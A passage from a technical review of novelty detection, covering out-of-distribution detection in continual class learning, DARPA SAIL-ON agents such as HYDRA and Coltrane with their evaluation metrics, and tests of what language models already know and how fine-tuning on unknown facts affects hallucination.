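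| ImageNet-R, forty tasks | 44.80% | 44.03% | 73.95% | 72.38% |

The paper doesn't specify which error its FPR95 counts, but the reductions are comparable in either case.

Sharp boundaries help with birds because a new species may differ from a known one only in its markings. On ImageNet-R, the model has to recognise a sketch and an origami figure as the same object, and narrow curves make it less tolerant of such variation. On CUB-200, making the curves narrow for every task lowered average FPR95 across three ways of dividing the classes from 63.48% to 60.12%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 78.36% to 76.11%. Widths that depended on the task reduced FPR95 further, to 58.03%, and kept accuracy at 78.02%.

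FPR95 understates the benefit on ImageNet-R, where AUROC in the forty-task test rose from 0.846 to 0.864. But part of the problem came from the choice of score. In the ten-task test on CUB-200, the classifier with one width had an FPR95 of 56.97% with its largest logit as the score, while the full method, which uses softmax confidence, had 68.28%. In the five-task test, the full method did better, with 48.73% against 54.17% for the largest logit.

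Detection is sometimes best for the oldest classes. Aljundi and colleagues found this even when the model replayed stored images. They suggest that the model could learn the first batch of classes without restrictions, but had to protect what it already knew while learning later batches.

The difference may also come from the test, which counts an image as known only if the model still classifies it correctly. This excludes forgotten images, which a model biased towards recent classes would probably score lowest. A separate test measured how well forgotten images could be told from new ones. In one late stage of training on 200 everyday classes, with 25 stored images per class, even the best threshold on softmax confidence had a 46.5% error rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

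### What each remedy needs

Another approach retrains the detector after each update. BER, a method by Miao and colleagues, freezes the feature extractor and the main classifier, then trains a second classifier used only for detection. It blends images from different recent classes to imitate new inputs, and trains the second classifier to score these blends as unfamiliar. It also mixes a trace of a recent image into each stored image of an old class, and trains the second classifier to score the result as familiar. With iCaRL on CIFAR-100, BER raised AUROC from 0.704 to 0.742.

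*TOOD* reports mixed results for BER. With iCaRL on CIFAR-10, BER scored 0.735, well above the per-task correction's 0.665. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.577, slightly below uncorrected energy at 0.581. Each BER figure comes from a single training run. Combining the two methods brought no consistent gain.

Designers can also change how the main model trains, but this may reduce its classification accuracy. In the ten-task test from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of BiC from 0.647 to 0.721 but lowered its average accuracy from 62.0% to 55.9%. PixMix, which mixes fractal patterns into the training images, was usually less harmful. With iCaRL and twenty tasks, it improved accuracy by 7.6 points and AUROC by 0.051.

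The next table compares what the remedies require. All of them assume labelled training data for each new batch of classes. "Fresh labels" means additional labels for inputs that the system receives after deployment.

| Remedy | Stored examples | Task boundaries | Frozen feature extractor | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the threshold | A sample of known inputs | No | No | Only to measure misses |
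| Refitting a distance score | Old images or class statistics | To know when to refit | Preferable | No |
| Per-task correction | A few images from each task | A record of each class's task | No | No |
| BER | Images of old classes | Yes | While training the detector | No |
| TA-KAN | No | During training | Yes | No |

Resetting the threshold is the simplest of these, but the sample used to set it should include every class the system knows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* suggests using statistics from the current task or a small validation set. If older classes score lower, a threshold that accepts 95% of images from the newest task will flag more than 5% of images from older ones.

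Stored examples may be mislabeled in an open-world learner that labels its own data. If the detector missed some leopards earlier and the learner stored them as servals, the per-task correction will treat their scores as typical of servals. Stored images may also be out of date, for example if they all come from the dry season and the camera now photographs zebras in rain.

TA-KAN avoids storing images, but its schedule of widths depends on the total number of tasks, which an open-world learner doesn't know in advance. The researchers suggest giving additional tasks a width factor of 1, but the classes in those tasks would lack the sharper boundaries once they became old.

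### When a new class becomes known

Once a camera's model has learned to recognize leopards, flagging one as new is a false alarm. Evaluators therefore have to relabel their test images after each update, and designers who use a collection of new inputs to set the threshold have to remove leopards from it.

Papers differ on whether classes that the model will learn later count as new in the meantime. Miao and colleagues and *TOOD* take their new inputs from separate datasets, which the model never learns. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* uses the classes of the next task, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* and Aljundi and colleagues use classes from all later tasks.

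Testing on classes the model will learn later resembles open-world learning, where a learner encounters leopards before it learns them. But the set of new classes then changes at every stage, so AUROC can fall because the remaining classes are harder to detect, even if the model has not become worse. Measuring OOD forgetting therefore requires inputs that stay new at every stage.

Separate datasets meet that requirement, but a detector may recognise their images by style instead of content. Aljundi and colleagues found detection much easier when each task came from a different dataset than when all the tasks came from one. An evaluator could avoid both problems by using a single dataset and never training on some of its classes.

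## Novelty in agents that act: the DARPA SAIL-ON programme

From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a research programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), which covered both classifiers and agents that act. An agent that plays a game or drives a vehicle can often detect its own mistakes, because a change in its surroundings makes some of its actions fail. A classifier that mislabels a leopard in a camera image receives no sign of the error unless someone corrects it.

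DARPA's programme summary, *SAIL-ON*, contrasts AI that beats champions at chess and Go with the conditions that troops face, such as an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain. Holder and colleagues explain that the programme also set out to fix a flaw in earlier research. The same people had often designed both an agent and its tests, so the novelties were not truly unexpected. SAIL-ON selected ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the groups so that the designers did not know which changes their agents would face. Each agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one game.

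The evaluation teams built novelty generators for Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom and CartPole, the pole-balancing simulation described earlier. They also built tests of image and activity recognition, and the programme developed a separate military domain. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and the military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess:

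| Category | Type | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| | Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes the agent's piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
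| | Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| | Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Some of these changes are visible before the first move, while others appear only during play. For example, an agent could play several moves without seeing any sign that captures now work differently.

### Scoring a trial

A trial is a sequence of tasks, such as 100 games of Monopoly. It begins under normal conditions, and a novelty appears at a point unknown to the agent. The novelty usually lasts until the end of the trial. For comparison, a baseline agent that plays well but has no means of handling novelty faces the same conditions. Evaluators repeat the trial many times and vary when the novelty starts.

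Three measures cover detection:

- Correctly detected trials are the share of trials in which the agent reports novelty after it has begun and not before.
- Detection delay is the number of tasks that pass before the agent reports the novelty, averaged over correctly detected trials only.
- The false-positive measure is the share of trials in which the agent reports novelty before there is any.

A single early false alarm spoils the whole trial. For example, if a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each normal game, only 36% of trials will have no false alarm in 20 normal games (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so even perfect detection afterwards can't raise the score above 36%. With three normal games, the limit would be 86%.

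Two more measures cover performance. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) divides the agent's performance after the novelty by the baseline's performance before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the novelty. For example, if the baseline wins 80% of its games before the novelty and 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, NRP is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and PTI is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.67.

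NRP = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

PTI = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67

The agent wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did under normal conditions, and twice as often as the baseline does on the novel tasks. A PTI of 0.5 would mean that the two did equally well. Evaluators also calculate both measures for the first tenth of the novel tasks, and PTI for the last tenth, to see how quickly an agent recovers and how well it performs by the end.

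Neither number is enough on its own to tell whether an agent adapted. In the same illustration, an agent that played better than the baseline could fall from 0.95 to 0.84, never recover, and still have an NRP of 1.05. PTI can also make a poor result look good, because an agent that wins 2% of games when the baseline wins 1% gets the same 0.67.

### HYDRA: searching for a better model

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe HYDRA, an agent that plans with an explicit model of its world and repairs the model when its predictions fail. It works in four steps:

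1. Predict. The model is written in PDDL+, a planning language that covers the agent's actions and also processes outside its control, such as a bird's flight after launch. Simulating a plan in the model gives a series of expected states.
2. Compare. The inconsistency score is C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖, where sᵢ is the observed state at step i, ŝᵢ is the expected one and n is the number of steps. The constant γ is between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. This stops small errors that build up over time from dominating the score.
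3. Flag. HYDRA acts when C exceeds a threshold that the designers set by hand. In CartPole++, a three-dimensional version of CartPole, the model is accurate and the threshold is 0.009. Angry Birds is harder to model, so HYDRA waits until its prediction errors have been too large for more than three episodes in a row, unless it sees an unknown object.
4. Repair. The designers list the numbers that HYDRA may change, with a step size for each. HYDRA tries changes, simulates the same plan in each altered model and recalculates C. It prefers repairs that lower C with few changes, and stops when C falls below the threshold.

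In one experiment, Mohan and colleagues raised the cart's mass from 1 to 10. One of HYDRA's repairs added exactly 9 to the mass in the model, which brought C down to 0.0068. Searching over combinations of changes took 19 seconds, compared with an average of 1.3 seconds when each repair could change only one number.

HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum when the cart became heavier, and returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes. Mohan and colleagues compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The DQN's performance fell to about 20%, and it needed 300 episodes of further training to reach about 40%. HYDRA had to correct one number, while the DQN's knowledge of how to balance the pole was spread across its weights.

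When gravity rose from 9.8 to 20 m/s², HYDRA's performance hardly changed and it did not repair its model. At 40, it attempted a repair in 30% of trials and did only slightly worse. At 80, the cart became uncontrollable, and HYDRA kept searching for a repair although none could have restored control. So even when a high inconsistency score shows that the model is wrong, correcting it won't always help.

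HYDRA can also make a wrong repair, because it may act on evidence from a single episode. This sometimes happened when the researchers made the agent's pushes four times as strong. The repaired model then did not match later episodes, and HYDRA corrected it. An image classifier that learns a false species from photographs of zebras in fog gets no such correction unless someone checks its labels.

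A change can also make a task easier. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls this a shortcut novelty. It calls a change that makes the best solution longer a barrier, and one that leaves its length the same a delta. If a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent that has learned to fetch the key may keep fetching it. Its plan still works, so a monitor that checks only for falling scores would miss the change.

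HYDRA can detect a shortcut because it checks its predictions against what happens, as well as comparing scores. In a Minecraft task that involves making a pogo stick, the researchers made each tree yield more logs. HYDRA found more logs than its model predicted and updated the model after one episode. Its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 because it needed fewer actions.

HYDRA's reward monitor, which compares expected and actual scores in Angry Birds, had an AUROC of 0.909 when gravity stopped affecting the birds. Its AUROC was 0.528 to 0.536, close to chance, when the novelty was a new block, a new bird or a storm. The separate monitor for unknown objects also misclassified a new orange bird as a familiar red one, although HYDRA could still play the game.

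The repair method works only if the cause of the change is on the designers' list, and it assumes a single cause. Mohan and colleagues considered eight types of novelty. They report evidence that HYDRA can detect and accommodate two of them, changed attributes and changed global constraints, and can detect two others.

### Coltrane: writing new rules

Coltrane can change the structure of its model as well as the numbers in it. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, describe how it plays Monopoly. It keeps a few hypotheses about each part of the game and reports novelty when none of them explains what it observes. If a single die shows an 8, Coltrane can immediately reject every hypothesis that the highest number is 6. A loaded die takes longer to detect, because Coltrane has to collect rolls until a statistical test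 rules out a fair one.

Coltrane then generates new hypotheses in the form of small programs, a technique called program synthesis. Suppose the price of Boardwalk doubles. The change might affect only Boardwalk, its colour group or the whole board, and it might also extend to rents. Coltrane keeps each possibility until later observations contradict it. Coltrane prefers small changes to the rules, but when a player lands on an unexpected space, it may have to track thousands of possible boards.

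Coltrane chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and concentrates on moves that have led to good results. It stops each simulation after 100 game actions and estimates the outcome from each player's expected cash flow. When the rules change, it recalculates those estimates.

Loyall and colleagues tested Coltrane on 11 novelties of their own, playing 100 games of each with detection off and 100 with it on. Detection raised wins from 484 to 545 out of 1,100 (p = 0.01), but the improvement was significant for only two novelties individually. When red properties became cheap and their rents rose tenfold, wins rose from 43 to 64. When Boardwalk took up ten spaces, they rose from 39 to 61. Coltrane also perfectly detected a swap of Boardwalk and Park Place, but knowing about the swap gave it little to exploit, and it won 40 games with detection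 on and 45 with it off, a difference well within chance.

Independent evaluators then tested Coltrane on novelties that its designers had not seen. It detected 66% of them, usually within the first affected game. Its win rate against three opponents was 50.0% before the novelties and 51.8% after them.

In the pogo-stick task, independent evaluators found that Coltrane detected 64% of novelties but completed only 34% of the affected games. The designers' own tests suggest one reason for the gap. Coltrane detected all eight of their novelties perfectly, yet scored zero on two. One put fences around the trees. The other only changed the material of the outer walls, which had no bearing on the task. Coltrane seems to have run out of time because it was forming hypotheses about so many unfamiliar blocks. Detecting this change made its performance worse, since it could otherwise have made the pogo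 stick as usual. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Coltrane*, later described the aim more narrowly, as recognising changes that affect the task.

### A neurosymbolic agent

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes an agent that combines symbolic planning with neural networks. The agent treats a failed prediction as a sign that its knowledge is incomplete. If it can still complete its task, it may carry on and investigate later. Otherwise, it starts exploring at once.

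Goel and colleagues classify novelties by their effect on the agent's task. Suppose a stranger called the supplier appears while the agent is making a pogo stick. The novelty is "prohibitive" if the agent can't make a successful plan without knowing about the supplier, for example because only the supplier has a necessary ingredient. It is "obstructive" if it makes one of the agent's actions fail, "beneficial" if knowing about it allows a shorter plan, and a "nuisance" if knowing about it doesn't help. (Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" in a different sense.) The agent has to experiment with the supplier to find out which category applies.

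An agent encounters too many possible novelties to investigate them all. Even a new arrangement of trees creates spatial relationships that it has never seen. When the agent has a task to finish, it therefore explores only novelties that threaten the task or are very conspicuous. Coltrane's wall blocks would be a nuisance novelty, which this restriction is meant to filter out. Goel and colleagues report that their agents completed tasks efficiently despite novelties that an evaluation team had hidden from the designers.

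### Winning without detecting

A Monopoly agent shows that detection and performance can be only weakly linked. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports the agent's results from an independent SAIL-ON evaluation, in which it played against three baseline agents and won 76.5% of the games that contained no novelty. The labels in the table come from an earlier version of the hierarchy. Class novelties are new kinds of property or action, attribute novelties are changes such as different rents or mortgage rates, and representation novelties rearrange the board or the colour groups. The evaluators rated each novelty as easy, medium or hard.

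| Novelty | Detected: easy, medium, hard | Games won: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Attribute | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Representation | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The agent detected only 32% of the medium and hard representation novelties, but it won slightly more games than usual. It detected 48% of the hard class novelties but won only 29% of those games. The best rival won 43%, although no rival detected more than 24% of the hard class novelties. Across the nine cells, the correlation between detection and games won is only about 0.17.

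The agent's design probably explains much of this. It looks one move ahead and uses a formula to value each possible position, based on its assets, the rents it expects to collect and pay, and its chances of completing a colour group. Rents, board positions and dice odds are inputs to the formula, so if properties move, the agent can enter their new positions and play on. The formula may have no input for a new kind of property or action, so the agent could detect one and still have no way to work out how to respond. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not check such explanations because the evaluators kept the novelties secret.

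The 32% detection rate may understate how often the agent noticed the novelty, because a detection counts only if there was no earlier false alarm. An agent that reported novelty too soon and then responded correctly would still fail the test. The results show that an agent can score badly on detection and still play well, but not that it played well without registering the change in any form.

### Telling the agent that something has changed

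An evaluator can separate detection from adaptation by telling the agent when the novelty begins. Gamage and colleagues use this "informed" test for some agents in NovPhy, their version of Angry Birds. In the "uninformed" test, the agent must also detect the novelty. NovPhy has one novelty for each of the eight types and applies it to five kinds of physical problem, such as making an object roll or fall onto a target. The usual solution no longer works after the change, so an agent can detect novelty by monitoring its failures.

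The researchers also tested 47 people, none of them experienced players. The participants correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, after 1.07 tasks on average, so they usually noticed it in the first affected task. The best of the agents that had to detect novelty themselves averaged about 45% and took about eight tasks. An agent that fired birds at random still averaged 28%, because its pass rate sometimes changed at the right time by chance.

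People had far fewer chances than agents to raise a false alarm, because they played one to four normal tasks before the novelty while agents played up to 40. People also saw many of the novelties on screen before they took a shot, whereas these agents relied on changes in their pass rates. The gap in detection scores therefore exaggerates the difference in ability, though these advantages are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

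The next table shows how well people and some of the agents adapted, measured by pass rate on the last two of four novel tasks for people and the last 20 of 40 for agents. All three agents in the table were informed. The adaptive DQN and the adaptive relational agent, which is also a neural network, add a component called NAPPING, designed for open-world learning.

| Novelty | People | DQN that keeps training | Adaptive DQN | Adaptive relational agent |
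|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: a pig or block in a new colour | 95% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Agents: a fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 21% | 73% | 67% |
| Actions: a rising air current becomes stronger | 78% | 13% | 56% | 63% |
| Interactions: round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 24% | 75% | 72% |
| Relations: the slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Environment: gravity is reversed | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
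| Goals: the air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 9% | 45% | 54% |
| Events: a storm follows the first bird | 76% | 21% | 21% | 20% |

Every agent was warned that something had changed, but the warning did not ensure that it could adapt. When the slingshot moved or gravity reversed, the agents almost never recovered, because they aimed with a supplied trajectory planner that still used the original slingshot position and gravity. With other novelties, performance depended heavily on how the agent adapted. The adaptive DQN passed 75% of tasks with the magnetic objects, compared with 24% for the version that simply kept training.

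The magnetic objects were also the only novelty on which the adaptive agents did better than people, but the agents had ten times as many tasks in which to adapt. After four tasks, the number that people received, neither agent had reached the human level.

NovPhy does not show how much an agent loses by having to detect novelty itself, because the researchers did not test any agent both with and without telling it about the novelty. They told all the learning agents and none of the agents that followed fixed strategies. Coltrane's test with detection on and off comes closer, but it compares imperfect detection with none. A complete experiment would run the same agent with no detection, with its own detector and with a perfect warning.

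### Lessons from the programme

Holder and colleagues conclude that performance after a novelty did not directly depend on accurate detection. Some of NovPhy's human results are consistent with this, since people adapted equally well to the stronger air current whether or not they noticed it when it required only a slightly different aim. But in several other tests, people who took longer to detect the novelty adapted less well. Detection can also matter inside an agent whose official reports are unreliable. HYDRA looks for a repair only after its inconsistency score crosses the threshold, so if it misses a novelty at that stage, it keeps its old model.

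The programme also found that characterisation (working out what kind of novelty has occurred) did not significantly help agents adapt. In the final phase, agents had to describe novelties in a shared language based on the hierarchy. Such descriptions may have little practical use, since labelling a change an "interaction" doesn't help an agent aim. The finding may apply less to more specific characterisations, such as HYDRA's repairs. Adding 9 to the cart's mass, for example, both identifies the change and corrects the model.

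Some agents needed no adaptation because their methods did not depend on the details that changed. Holder and colleagues call these agents robust, and conclude that good performance can come from a mix of resilience and adaptability. An agent that spends resources looking for novelty has fewer left for responding to it, as Coltrane's trouble with the wall blocks illustrates. But a robust agent may never discover that a locked door is now open.

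The firewall made these findings more credible, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties makes it difficult for reviewers to verify results. They also found no clear way to measure a novelty's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. This makes scores from different domains hard to compare.

### Why class learners still need detection

Kim and colleagues proved that a model that learns classes in batches needs good novelty detection. This is compatible with the SAIL-ON results because classifiers and acting agents are judged differently. If a classifier accepts a leopard as a serval, its answer is wrong. An agent's score depends on whether its actions succeed, and the same action may be right before and after a change. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bridge closed. If the detour leads straight onto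 a ferry, the car can cross the river without detecting that the ferry is new, but if there is only a sign suggesting the ferry, the car has to work out what the sign means.

Holder and colleagues note that agents in interactive domains also receive feedback as they act, while systems in perceptual domains have to obtain it, for example by requesting labels. A classifier that identifies an animal as a serval with high confidence has no reason to request a label, even if the classification is wrong. A Monopoly agent that overlooks a rent increase still has to pay the higher rent, and can then correct its estimate.

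According to Balloch and colleagues, tests of adaptation to novelty measure performance only in the current world, while tests of continual learning also cover everything the model learned before. HYDRA can replace the cart's old mass with the new one, but a camera's classifier has to keep recognising zebras after it learns leopards. If light and heavy carts alternated, HYDRA would need to work out which cart it had, and its task would be more like a class learner's.

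Finally, "detection" in Kim and colleagues' theorems is part of how the model computes its answer, whereas in SAIL-ON it is a report that the world has changed, made after the change and without an earlier false alarm. An agent could update its estimate of a rent without making such a report.

### Language models as repairers

SAIL-ON's agents relied mainly on planners, search and specialised neural networks. In their 2025 review, Holder and colleagues list language models as a future direction and suggest combining the models' reasoning with adaptation based on live sensor data. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies language models to the repair step. It uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, to repair planning models written in PDDL, the language that PDDL+ extends.

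A language model might generate a repair that is not on the designers' list, such as a new rule for how objects bounce. HYDRA's method could test that repair by simulating the last plan in the agent's repaired model of the environment and comparing the result with what happened. The agent would still need a trigger for requesting a repair.

Language models would also make SAIL-ON's firewall harder to maintain. Evaluators can hide a novelty from an agent's designers, but a language model's training data may describe a similar one. For example, the novelties that Mohan and colleagues used are public, so a model that handles them well may be relying on a published description.

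## Finding out what a language model does not already know

Nobody has a list of the facts that a language model has learned. Searching its training data would show which facts appeared there, but not which ones the model can still produce. Researchers therefore need to test whether a model already knows a fact before trying to teach it. These tests detect ignorance, which differs from novelty because a model may not know the answer to an ordinary question.

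### Why ordinary novelty scores mislead

A language model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text before it. The obvious novelty score for a sentence is the average surprise, −log₂ p, over its tokens. The scores below are invented for illustration. Benedict is a small community in Hubbard County, Minnesota, and the hypothetical model doesn't know where it is.

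| Illustration | Status | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Known | 1 |
| 'Tis in France that one findeth Paris. | Known | 6 |
| Benedict is in Hubbard County. | True, but unknown to the model | 3 |
| Benedict is in Texas. | False | 2 |

A threshold of 4 bits flags only the archaic sentence about Paris, which contains no new fact, and accepts both sentences about Benedict. Most tokens in a sentence reflect its wording, so the average mostly reflects the wording too. Scoring only the last word wouldn't fix this, since "Texas" may be fairly probable just because many American places are in Texas.

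### Repeated sampling

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, define knowledge by behaviour. A model knows the answer to a question if it gives that answer when asked. One attempt isn't enough, because the answer can change with the prompt and with random choices during sampling. Their test, SliCK, therefore makes 170 attempts per question. One of their real examples is "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?", and the correct answer is "journalist". With invented counts, the test runs like this:

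1. Write 10 prompts. Each contains four other questions of the same kind with their answers, followed by the question about McGrew.
2. Get one answer per prompt at temperature 0, which means that the model always picks the most probable next token. Illustration: it answers "film director" six times and "actor" four times, so 0 of 10 are correct.
3. Get 16 more answers per prompt at temperature 0.5, which adds some randomness. Illustration: 6 of these 160 answers are "journalist", or about 4%.
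4. Assign a category. The model never gives the right answer at temperature 0 but sometimes does with randomness, so the fact is WeaklyKnown.

The next table shows all four categories, with the share of the researchers' dataset that fell into each.

| Category | Correct at temperature 0 | Correct with randomness | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always | Not considered | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
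| MaybeKnown | Sometimes | Not considered | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never | Sometimes | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never | Never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The test can wrongly classify a fact as Unknown. If the model gives the right answer in 1% of independent samples, all 160 samples will miss it 20% of the time, compared with 85% for a single prompt and 16 samples. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than 10 prompts, the model did better on the Unknown group after training, which suggests that the group contained facts it already knew. The wording of an answer can cause the same mistake. The researchers score answers by exact match, so "Minnesota" would be wrong as the location of Benedict because the reference answer is "Hubbard County".

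Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the correct answer is a US state and the model names one of the fifty at random. There is a 96% chance that at least one of 160 samples will be right, in which case the test would classify the fact as WeaklyKnown.

Repeated sampling also needs a reference answer, which often comes from the text the model might learn. If that text says that Paris is in Belgium, a model that answers "France" 170 times will fail every attempt. The test would then count a false claim as a gap in the model's knowledge.

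P(True) is a test that takes less compute than SliCK. It shows the model the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct. Gekhman and colleagues made a preliminary comparison in which both tests labelled the same share of facts as unknown. After training, the model correctly answered more questions about the facts P(True) had labelled unknown than about those SliCK had, so SliCK seems to have been better at identifying what the model did not know.

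### Tests that don't need the answer

Some tests can run on a question whose answer nobody has supplied:

- Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The test samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Illustration: of ten answers about McGrew, five say "journalist" or "reporter", three say "actor" and two say "musician". The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.03. If all ten said "film director", it would be zero, so the test misses errors that the model makes consistently. It can also raise a false alarm when a question has many good answers, such as "Name a town in Texas."
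- A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts whether its answer will be correct. Developers need true answers to train the probe but not to use it. A probe can learn a shortcut, for instance that questions about capitals are usually easier than questions about villages, and then fail on other kinds of question.
- Familiar-entity features are patterns of internal activity that respond when a question names a person, place or thing that the model recognises. Finding them requires examples of familiar and unfamiliar names, but using them doesn't require the answer. They fail when the model recognises the name but lacks the particular fact. A model can know a great deal about Paris without knowing when a small museum there opened.

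Semantic entropy can also help with the false claim about Paris. If the model's answers agree with each other but contradict the text, the model has probably learned a different answer, and the two answers should be checked by a person or against another source. If the model's answers differ in meaning, the model is more likely to lack the fact.

### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

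Gekhman and colleagues used SliCK to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples after pre-training, a model's main training. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is located. They varied the share of Unknown questions in the training set but kept the total number of questions constant. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

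The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown facts made almost no difference up to that point. When training continued for 50 passes, the model learned all the Unknown facts, and its test accuracy fell.

A simple equation described this pattern well (R² = 0.86):

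test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here, k and u are the known and Unknown facts that the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. Learning an Unknown fact therefore hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. The damage extended to seven kinds of fact absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

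The researchers also trained separate models on each category alone. The table gives accuracy on all test questions at the best stopping point and after 50 passes. The last column covers only the test facts that the original model knew best.

| Training facts | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
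| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

After 50 passes on Unknown facts, the model failed 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. The experiments used only one model because classifying the whole dataset took more than 15 million runs.

### A replication and a dispute about the cause

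*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the Unknown facts.

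Kaplan and colleagues disagree with the 2024 paper about why this happens. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its earlier knowledge doesn't support. If so, the harm should depend on how many unknown facts the model learns, whatever their subjects are called. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with made-up places. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. They also made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two parts of a name with pieces of an identifier. Each model learned the countries of 10,000 of these places.

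| Made-up place | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million places, realistic names lowered the score by 39 points and identifiers lowered it by at most 4. The model learned the new facts completely in every case, so the number of unknown facts can't explain the difference.

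Kaplan and colleagues explain it by treating the model as a memory that links each subject to an answer. The subject's representation, k, is a list of numbers, and each possible answer y has its own list, u_y. When the model learns that a new subject has answer a, the logit of y for an old subject changes by:

change = η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

The angle brackets measure how closely two lists align, η is the size of the training step, and ū is the average of the answers' lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. The first factor depends on the answers, and the second on how much the two subjects overlap. For example, suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the first factor for "Greece" is 1, and Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.7. The logit for "Greece" then rises by 0.7 when someone asks about Milan. If "Italy" had led by only 0.5 and its own logit didn't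 change, the model now answers that Milan is in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it would still answer "Italy".

The formula predicts which facts the model is most likely to forget, but not exactly how many. The experiment also covered only one kind of fact, the country a place is in, so it doesn't show whether overlap explains the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found in unrelated kinds of question. A habit of answering without support could still contribute to that damage.

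The researchers reduced the forgetting with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. In later training, they penalised differences between the model's output probabilities and the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. Penalising changes in the model's weights instead was much less effective, because small changes in weights can still alter the answers.

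Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data did less damage than fine-tuning on isolated unknown facts. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions and replies, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the original model's. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 1.7 points below the peak.

### Predicting unwanted spread

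Knowledge tests measure whether a model has a fact, but a designer may also want to predict how learning a new text will affect the model's answers on other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that the probability the model assigns to a single word before training helps predict this effect.

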